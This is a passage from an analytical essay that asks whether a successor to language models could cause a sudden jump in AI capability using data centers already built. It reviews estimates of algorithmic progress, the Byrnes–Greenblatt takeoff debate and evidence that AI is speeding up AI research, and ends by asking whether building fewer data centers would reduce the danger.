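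If a large developer made the discovery, the access effect might not appear for some time. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly when people change jobs, leak information or make the same discovery independently.

If useful performance had a ceiling, smaller developers could catch up once the leader reached it. Even then, the leader could run more copies of its model, or faster ones, and use them to find and fix weaknesses before others exploited them. This could work fairly well in computer security but is less promising in biology, where even a much better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

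## Have AI or other technologies made sudden jumps of this kind before?

No recent AI method is known to have cut the compute needed for a given result a thousandfold when it first appeared. Estimates of the compute savings from the biggest single advances range from about sevenfold to about eightyfold, and developers took years to achieve the full savings. But the usual measurements leave out advances that make something possible for the first time, and a successor to language models might be one of those.

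### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and working out how much compute each year's methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained later networks on the same photographs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, then calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times better.

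No single step was large. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and each later record holder improved on the one before by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6. The overall gain was 44-fold, but it would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it had almost reached its final accuracy.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling formula in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more valuable every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years this adds up to a factor of about 22,000, though they found no gain that large in their data.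 Progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but they did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speedup.

Newer estimates disagree widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale and compares their scores with their training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute used to train a model to each level that others have already reached. That model may have learned from a larger model's answers, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate based on the price of running models, adjusted for falling hardware prices.

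For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of each year's published recipe and each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) surveys the evidence and gives a best guess.

| Source | What it estimates | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
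| Ho and colleagues | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Training small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training the most efficient language models | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Matching a level others have reached | 60× |
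| Epoch AI | All training of language models | 10× (2–50×) |

The rate matters because a successor would have to compete with language models that are still improving. If language models improved 2.7 times a year, they would make up a thousandfold disadvantage in about seven years. At ten times a year, they would need three. A high rate also makes a thousandfold gain less extraordinary, since ordinary progress would deliver as much fairly soon.

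Much of this progress came from better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed a factor of 12 over the six years and better models a factor of 3.7. Byrnes makes a similar argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8.

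A successor that learned from its own experience would benefit much less from carefully chosen text, so its advantage would have to come from the learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements in learning algorithms have given language models less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He takes this as a sign that developers quickly approach the limit of a given method, which would leave little research to do after a new one arrived.

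### Gains that grow with scale

A factor of 22,000 is hard to explain if individual improvements have been so modest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace it to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before transformers, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

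They then compared the two designs at larger sizes, treating the gain as a function of compute. If a new method needs only C/f(C) to match what an old method does with C, its gain at that scale is f(C). For most inventions f hardly changed as C grew, but for the transformer it rose steeply:

| Where the comparison was made | Transformer's gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small experiment, low performance level | 7.9× |
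| Small experiment, higher performance level | 29× |
| Extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | 77× |
| Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, early transformer recipe | 352× |

The other change whose value grew with scale was a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. By 2023, it gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than the smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare design changes.

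The larger figures are shaky. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments were tiny, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with extensive tuning.

If the pattern is real, though, it makes an overhang more dangerous. The transformer's advantage grew over several years because it depended on compute that developers still had to acquire. For a successor with the same property, that compute would already be installed. A method that looked ten times better in a small test might be hundreds of times better in its first full-size run.

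Such a method might also go unnoticed for longer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it can look unremarkable at small scale, or even worse than the existing method.

### What the measurements miss

The 44-fold gain in image recognition leaves out any gain from AlexNet, because the measurement starts with AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this as a major limitation. Nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and it might be an absurdly large amount.

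Hernandez and Brown's clearest example is the board game Go. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games, and its later program AlphaGo beat top human Go players. Scaling up DQN until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. If the comparison goes back further, to searching through every possibility, the saving in compute is astronomical. They therefore think efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterward.

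If a successor did the same work as language models at lower cost, the measured record would be a fair guide to the size of the gain, and an immediate thousandfold gain would be far outside it. If it could instead do something that language models couldn't do at any affordable size, such as learning an unfamiliar profession from a few months on the job, there would be no earlier cost to compare with. In that case g would have no clear value, and the record would be little help in predicting the size of the step. The figure for Go is only a guess, and AlphaGo drew on several years of published work that had already produced weaker Go programs.

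### Neural networks on gaming cards

In 2010 and 2011, every team in the ImageNet contest mislabeled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012, AlexNet mislabeled 16.4 percent, while every other team still mislabeled at least 25 percent. Its developers had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. But AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that the result was not more than ten years ahead of the previous trend, though only two earlier contests were available for comparison.

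Deep learning spread quickly among specialists. Charts in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* show that one or two contest entries used it in 2012 and almost all did a year later.

Existing hardware clearly helped, since any laboratory could buy a gaming card. But researchers took years to use even a small part of what was available. According to Hernandez and Brown, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about eight, and most of the remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from using more chips for longer. AlexNet used two gaming cards, so 40,000 times its hardware would be 80,000 cards. Manufacturers were selling tens of millions a year at the time.

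Nobody could have used 80,000 cards in 2012, because they were scattered among gamers' computers, no software could train one network on all of them, and no investor had a reason to pay for it. AI companies have since solved these problems for today's models, so a successor would probably not need six years to spread across the available hardware.

### Transformers

Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read a text one word after another, so each step has to wait for the one before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the words of a training passage at once. In a translation test, it needed 9 times less compute than Google's recurrent system from the year before and 61 times less than a leading system from 2014. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.2 over other designs, with an uncertainty range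 of 3.3 to 45.7, and that this gain was equal to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Within about two years of the publication of the transformer design, most of the leading language models used it. The general public had little reason to notice until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the design was published.

Suitable GPUs were already on sale in 2017, which made it easy to switch to transformers, but developers still increased training compute in stages. Each larger model cost much more, and nobody could be sure it would be worth the money. The larger of the original transformers took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, more than 10,000 times as much. Companies that have already seen scaling work would probably scale up a successor to the transformer more aggressively, especially if they already owned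 the chips.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a closer match to the successor scenario because they arrived when large AI data centers already existed. These language models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, a skill that developers strengthen with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match them on tests of science and mathematics. Reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer, so some of the training gain comes from shifting compute to inference.

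About four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1. By the end of 2025, most new language models reasoned by default, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models had a small compute overhang. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage of training for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Those companies could therefore make the new stage ten or more times larger on chips they already had.

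A faster trend followed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out, so those models may not fully explain it. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, a separate measure, began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

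Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the index has since risen steadily, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra two years later. If companies had used up the whole overhang at once, the index would have jumped and then gone back to its old pace. But a tenfold gain equals only about 1.4 years of growth in training compute, so this case can't show how smoothly the world would absorb a thousandfold gain.

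### The language-model boom as an overhang

The technology writer Steve Newman thinks the whole boom since ChatGPT has been an overhang. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), he compares it to the rise of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Similarly, before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch production from other chips to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers, where an AI could take part in it. Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022.

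A thousandfold increase in a little over four years is one doubling about every five months. That is extremely fast for an industry, but slow compared with copying a program. Most of Newman's overhang was factories that could make AI chips, and the chips still had to be made and installed. A successor could use chips that were already running. But AI companies have now taken up much of the spare manufacturing capacity, so growth after the first jump might be slower than it was after ChatGPT.

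### Overhangs in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for overhangs and found no examples. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of possible abrupt progress. He looked for a steady trend, a halt, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. When he found a similar pattern, he checked whether an outside event such as a war or a law had caused the halt, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

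The closest precedent is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963. In between, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose rapidly for two years, nearly caught up with the pre-1939 trend, and then stalled again. With more money at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and the rise would have been smoother.

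Heninger also looked at Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but found no usable figures on production costs. Consumption was lower after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

Readers of the study suggested some exceptions. One pointed to the US Navy. A treaty had restricted its shipbuilding between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and during the Second World War its fleet of aircraft carriers grew about eightfold, counting each small carrier as 0.3 of a large one. Heninger found signs of an overhang in the American figures, but not in those for most other great powers, and concluded that the data were too poor to trust. Another reader objected that the US built carriers because it was at war, and would have done so without the treaty. A different reader thought AI itself was an example, since researchers have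 often set new records soon after a hardware upgrade just by running methods that were previously too slow.

Little of this applies to a new kind of AI. Heninger argues that catch-up growth was lacking because bans tend to last, investors and talented people leave, and demand for the input falls. A discovery during a boom would have the opposite effects.

Two technologies he set aside are more relevant, because their progress slowed when the old design reached its limits and recovered with a new one. Optical cables improved through several generations, most of which needed one important change. The fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late, and capacity then rose unusually fast until it returned to the earlier trend. Particle accelerators went through three such waves between 1930 and 2010. A participant in the discussion noted that a new type of accelerator might eventually be a few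 orders of magnitude better, but that engineers needed several rounds of machines to get there.

These cases suggest that a new paradigm can bring a burst of progress, especially if it needs several ideas to work together. But engineers had to build each accelerator and lay each cable. If a new AI paradigm needs only new software, each round of improvement could be much shorter.

### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

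Byrnes associates one common objection with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. If a method were vastly better and very lucrative, many people would be looking for it, and somebody would usually have found a weaker version first. That version would attract money and researchers, who would improve it step by step. Progress might be fast, but the best version would not come as a surprise.

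In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when the potential profit is very large. His counterexamples are inventions that could have come years earlier: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are weak evidence, since few people were looking for such improvements and nobody was spending billions. Bitcoin took years to become important. The chain reaction fits best, because a pile of uranium below the critical size does almost nothing, so there was no weaker version to develop into a business. Even so, almost four years passed between the discovery of fission and the first reactor, and the bomb required enormous new factories.

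Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a very hard problem can have an uncomplicated answer, since many proofs that look elegant afterward took a great deal of work to find. A better learning algorithm could likewise be fairly simple and still take a long time to discover.

Neural networks may be a better test than any of these examples, because a very valuable method was feasible for years before most of the field adopted it in 2012. But weaker versions were already making money in the 1990s, when banks used neural networks to read checks. Anyone who had followed those systems closely would have been less surprised by AlexNet, which is roughly what we would expect if Christiano's argument is right.

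Byrnes considers the human cortex his strongest reply. The cortex is good evidence that an important discovery remains to be made, but weaker evidence that the discovery will come all at once. Researchers could find a partial version of the algorithm first, and it might already be useful enough to sell.

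## How long from a first working version to a superhuman one?

If a partial version of the new method were good enough to sell, people would have some warning before a far better version arrived. Byrnes expects the better version to follow within two years, and possibly within a week. He says most AI safety researchers think a scenario like his is extremely unlikely or already refuted.

### Why the last stretch could be short

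Byrnes measures from the point when the new method becomes clearly relevant to AGI, meaning that people use it widely for intellectual work or that many believe it will soon lead to AGI. Before that, he expects it to look like probabilistic programming does today, with a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but ignored by most AI researchers. He guesses that going from clear relevance to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his reading, the scenario in AI 2027, which is based on language models, requires millions of person-years for the same progress.

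His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human cortex has and language models lack. Once researchers had found it, they would have little left to work out. He sees another hint in how language models get their abilities. They imitate human text, so they become useful early, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A method that doesn't imitate lacks this early advantage and has to work things out for itself. Children can do this remarkably well. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A method like this would make most of its progress toward superintelligence before it could hold a conversation or do work that language models can't. Byrnes thinks any obstacle big enough to keep it from superintelligence would already have stopped it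 at an earlier stage.

He compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more. Developers would also have obvious ways to improve a human-level AI, such as giving it a larger network, running it faster, making it more curious or letting its copies share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers about the brain.

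Thirty person-years is two years' work for 15 people, which fits Byrnes's upper estimate. He expects each training run to take a couple of weeks. At the lower end of his estimate, a single run could take a system past both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. A developer that had a big lead and kept its work secret could go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would add months at best.

Byrnes expects AI to be easy to improve once somebody has the right method, so ordinary human effort would be enough, without the AI improving itself. AIs that were excellent at AI research would appear near the end and only shorten a period that was already short. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually assume instead that AI keeps getting harder to improve, but that AIs doing the research increase the effort even faster.

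### Why it could take much longer

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the fullest case for slower progress in a comment under Byrnes's essay. He argues that somebody will put an incomplete version of the method to use before anyone has the complete one. Developers could combine it with language models or train it first on human text, even if brains don't learn that way. Before the system reached human level, they could also use scale, speed and copying to make up for its weaknesses. For example, a company could run an inefficient version on an enormous cluster, or have many copies of an unreliable one check each other's work. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more hardware will have a system that automates large parts of AI research.

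A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but making these models as good as they are took many years of research. A new method would need its own software, training tasks and tests. When a run failed, developers would have to work out whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug, which can be slow with an unfamiliar learning system.

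Game-playing programs provide evidence for both slow and fast improvement. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. But in one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to better than the best in roughly 25 hours. Greenblatt warns that this exaggerates the speed, because the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer. Go also allows unlimited practice and gives a clear result at the end of every game, unlike most kinds of work. AlphaZero is good evidence that a system without human examples needn't stall at human level, but it is weak evidence of how fast such a system would improve at running a business.

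### Looking for the bottleneck

Byrnes replies that anyone who expects gradual progress must name the bottleneck. If scale is easy to add, the bottleneck must be something else. He can't think of anything that would let the new AI do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

Missing ideas are one candidate. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation should have been useful by itself, and an AI with half of them should be partly intelligent. A third participant replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

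Byrnes accepts that the brain has many essential parts, but thinks an AI that lacked any of them couldn't do more than language models can. That seems too strong, because people who lose the ability to form new memories can still talk and reason. At least one important part can therefore be missing without making the rest useless. Missing ideas could plausibly add a few years between the first working version and a superhuman one.

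Greenblatt's own candidate is inefficiency. He thinks it will take researchers a while to bring down the compute that early versions need, which he puts at about 1,000 human lifetimes' worth. The delay this causes depends on how much hardware the system already needs. Greenblatt guesses that once AIs match the best humans, each tenfold increase in compute will improve them by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured on the spread of human ability. He counts three standard deviations above the best human as strongly superhuman, so compute would have to grow by a factor of

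10^(3/1.2) ≈ 320.

If a system matched the best humans using ten H100s, its developers would need about 3,200 to reach superintelligence, and they could probably rent that many. If it needed 100,000 H100s to match the best humans, they would need 32 million, or most of the AI hardware running in late 2026. All the hardware OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would get them about halfway from the level of the best humans to superintelligence. The existing data centers could therefore be enough to reach superintelligence with an efficient method. With an inefficient one, the first part of that progress would use up much of the overhang, and developers would need better algorithms or more data centers for the rest.

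Experiments could be a bottleneck too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research as having two inputs, thinking and the compute to test ideas. If neither can substitute for the other, more thinking without more compute soon adds little. This limit is serious for language models, whose experiments take a lot of compute, but weak for a method that trains with a thousandth as much.

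The length of training runs also matters, because researchers often need the result of one run before they can plan the next. Two years is enough time for about 50 two-week runs, but only seven 100-day runs, the usual length for large language models. Fifty attempts seem like plenty to refine a method that already works, but seven might not be enough. Byrnes's estimate depends on short runs, which depend on the new method needing very little compute.

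Real-world tests can take longer than a training run. Finding out whether an AI can manage a company for a whole year takes a year, unless a simulation is good enough. But the developer could build the next version without waiting for the result, so slow tests would delay careful use of the AI more than they would delay its development.

### Data and the "paradigm tax"

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks whether another obstacle, a shortage of data, could stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI software. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts, by paying them to demonstrate their work or by building training tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better data itself. It could do this by, for instance,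 thinking longer about each example or devising hard problems whose answers it can check.

Forethought expects running out of human examples to slow every step by a similar proportion. If each step took 50 percent longer, successive steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress would still accelerate, but later. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. Running out of human examples should matter even less for a successor that had never relied on them.

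The "paradigm tax" is another obstacle to moving to new methods. Today's language models are good at AI research partly because their training data includes millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain and use today's techniques. Hardly any such material exists for a newly invented technique, so an AI that can match a good human researcher on transformers might be worse than that researcher on whatever replaces them. Developers could have the AI write thousands of examples of the new technique in use, but this takes time and compute, and models often learn less from such examples than from human writing.

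Language models would struggle most with unfamiliar techniques under a new paradigm, just when developers wanted their help to build the successor. Once the successor could do research, this problem should shrink quickly, because a system that learns from few examples could learn a new technique from a handful of papers. The early debugging would therefore be slower than experience with language models suggests, but the later stages need not be.

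Even a superhuman AI would still have to learn particular jobs. Byrnes thinks it could surpass any expert in an unfamiliar subject after a day of reading. Forethought is more cautious about how quickly AI could learn practical work. It calculates that 1,000 people who recorded themselves doing one job for four months would give an AI about 300 years of experience. Many companies would refuse to share such recordings at first, but Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn to automate most work within a year.

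Skills learned inside a data center might not transfer to the outside world. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. This supports Byrnes's view that one general method could learn many kinds of tasks. But in each case, the algorithm had to train again on the new material.

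### AI is already speeding up AI research

Until recently, the idea that AI might shorten this process was mostly theory. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually broad access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true factor could easily be 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speedup. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

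The estimated speedup depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main figure, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index, was 1.9. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

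Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute, which was not growing any faster than before. If the two had contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

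rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research work × experiment compute),

so if compute stays on its old path, research work has to grow by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speedup of about 12. Thomas Kwa of METR had reached a lower bound in July. Kwa (2026) calculated that if Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

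If a tenfold speedup carried over to work on a new kind of AI, Byrnes's 15 people would finish two years of work in about ten weeks. If the remaining work were a hundred times larger, at 3,000 person-years, 300 people would need one year instead of ten. But the tenfold figure comes from work on language models, which have been written about extensively, so the paradigm tax would reduce it. Most of the gain at Anthropic also came from AI assisting people. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

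The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the result means much. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he lists other possible explanations, including a one-time jump, tests that no longer measure ability well, and a shift of training compute toward reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support for the last explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A new training method can evidently speed up progress whether or not AI helped invent it.

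Hanson's deeper objection is that intelligence may be largely a big collection of separate skills, in which case an AI that excelled at AI research would still have to learn everything else one field at a time. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and much less in most other jobs. The objection is a real problem for Byrnes, whose estimates depend on intelligence having a simple core. But people learn thousands of different jobs with much the same kind of brain, so the skills can't be entirely separate.

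The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), had concluded that the feedback might overcome diminishing returns. In its 2026 report, Forethought concedes that if some improvements appear only when models train on more compute, progress on fixed hardware might be half as fast, which could stop the acceleration. A more efficient kind of AI would ease that limit for a while, because it would start with plenty of room to grow on existing chips. If Byrnes is right that the path from a first working version to a superhuman one is short, AI could get there without a self-sustaining loop.

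### If language models find the successor

In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to help find the new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a stubborn problem that might have a simple answer. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove it, which counts against his forecast.

The proof supports part of his argument, since the answer existed all through the years when nobody could find it. It also shows that a long record of human failure is a poor guide to how long strong AI will take to solve a problem. Anyone who expects a new learning algorithm to take decades to discover, because neuroscientists have looked for so long, should now be less confident.

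The proof is much weaker evidence that AI will soon find a successor. Mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove, and a proof can be checked line by line. Nobody can describe the missing learning algorithm that precisely. Researchers can judge a candidate only by running it, and a good one may look unremarkable in a small test. The proof also isn't evidence of how long it would take to get from a first working version to a superhuman one.

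In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel speeds up work on many problems but helps little with the hardest ones. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated conceptual breakthroughs. However, many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One success doesn't refute Naam's claim about repeated breakthroughs, but it is a reason to be less confident in it.

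If language models did make the discovery, it would probably happen at a company that could afford to run many of them. That company would already have the chips to scale up a crude first version immediately, without having to raise money. Its competitors, with similar models, might find the same idea within months. The discovery would then be less likely to come from the small, obscure team that Byrnes has in mind, and whichever group made it would be less likely to remain the only one with the method for long.

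### A smaller jump, or a faster one

The better language models are when the successor arrives, the less it adds at first. If they already did most scientific and office work, a new system at human level would change little until it surpassed them. Paul Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could also use up many of the opportunities a more dangerous one might exploit, such as insecure computers and unclaimed profits.

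Byrnes thinks this would not help enough. He expects that after five years of mediocre AGIs, the opportunities that only a much smarter system could find would still be there. He also thinks dividing the improvement into three or five steps wouldn't help, because at least one step would probably be enormous. This is possible, but a large total improvement doesn't imply it. A thousandfold efficiency gain divided into five equal steps is about fourfold per step, less than the yearly growth in the largest training runs. The steps might well be unequal, but he gives no strong reason to think one must contain most of the gain.

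A strong AI industry would also shorten the time from a first working version to a superhuman one. Its coding agents could adapt the new method to existing chips, run experiments and look for bugs, and its engineers already know how to manage very large training runs. Customers and investors won't care about a new method until it can do something language models can't, so the better those models are, the more advanced the method will be when it first attracts attention.

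Together, these effects can easily make the jump smaller but harder to respond to. If existing AI halved the remaining gain in capability and cut the development time to a tenth, capability would rise five times as fast during that period. A government that needed six months to pass an emergency law would be worse off than if the jump had been twice as large but spread over several years.

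## Would building fewer data centers reduce the danger?

If AI capability could jump before governments had time to pass an emergency law, they might do better to make the jump smaller in advance by slowing the construction of data centers. They can't prevent the discovery that would cause the jump, because no one knows what it will be.

### The case for building less

If fewer chips were in place, a developer that found a much better method would be able to run fewer copies of the new AI at first, and its first training runs would be smaller. To use more computing power, it would have to wait a year or more for new data centers. That would give governments and safety researchers time to study weaker versions before stronger ones existed.

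That delay would have the advantage of coming after the new kind of AI was discovered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's much stronger models could greatly reduce the risk. But much of that research might not apply to a successor that worked differently. Time after the discovery would be more useful because researchers could study the new system itself, and a shortage of hardware is one of the few things that could provide that time.

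Slower construction is also politically possible in the United States. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counts nine states where the current or incoming governor has paused construction or pledged to. About 41 percent of the country's planned data-center capacity is in those states. But most of the pledges affect only projects that builders haven't started. By Cleanview's count, the United States has 65 gigawatts of data-center capacity in operation and another 58 gigawatts under construction. Abandoning every unfinished site would cut the combined total by 47 percent, so slower construction could at most roughly halve it in the next two years.

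### What halving the stock would change

We can estimate the effect of building fewer data centers using Greenblatt's guess that an AI would need about 320 times more compute to go from matching the best humans to being strongly superhuman. Suppose a modest efficiency gain lets developers match the best humans with 100,000 H100s, and an extreme gain lets them do it with ten. These cases differ by a factor of 10,000, the same as the low and high values of g. About 40 million H100-equivalents are probably running in late 2026.

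| | Modest gain | Extreme gain |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to match the best humans | 100,000 | 10 |
| H100s needed to become strongly superhuman | 32 million | 3,200 |
| Full stock (40 million) divided by this need | 1.25 | 12,500 |
| Half the stock (20 million) divided by this need | 0.63 | 6,250 |

With the modest gain, halving the stock would leave too little hardware. At present growth rates, the smaller stock would reach 32 million in about six months, or later if construction stayed slow. With the extreme gain, halving the stock would make no important difference, because a developer could rent 3,200 H100s either way. Half as many copies could run, but at the high value of g, a site half the size of Colossus 2 could still run around 15 million.

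Nobody knows g in advance, so the benefit is a matter of probability. Suppose g is equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude between 10 and 100,000, and that the existing stock is dangerous only if g is above some threshold in that range. Halving the stock doubles the threshold. The chance that g lies between the old threshold and the new one is

log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5%.

A tenfold cut in hardware would raise this to 25 percent. Building fewer data centers would therefore help somewhat, but it would give little protection against the scenario that worries Byrnes.

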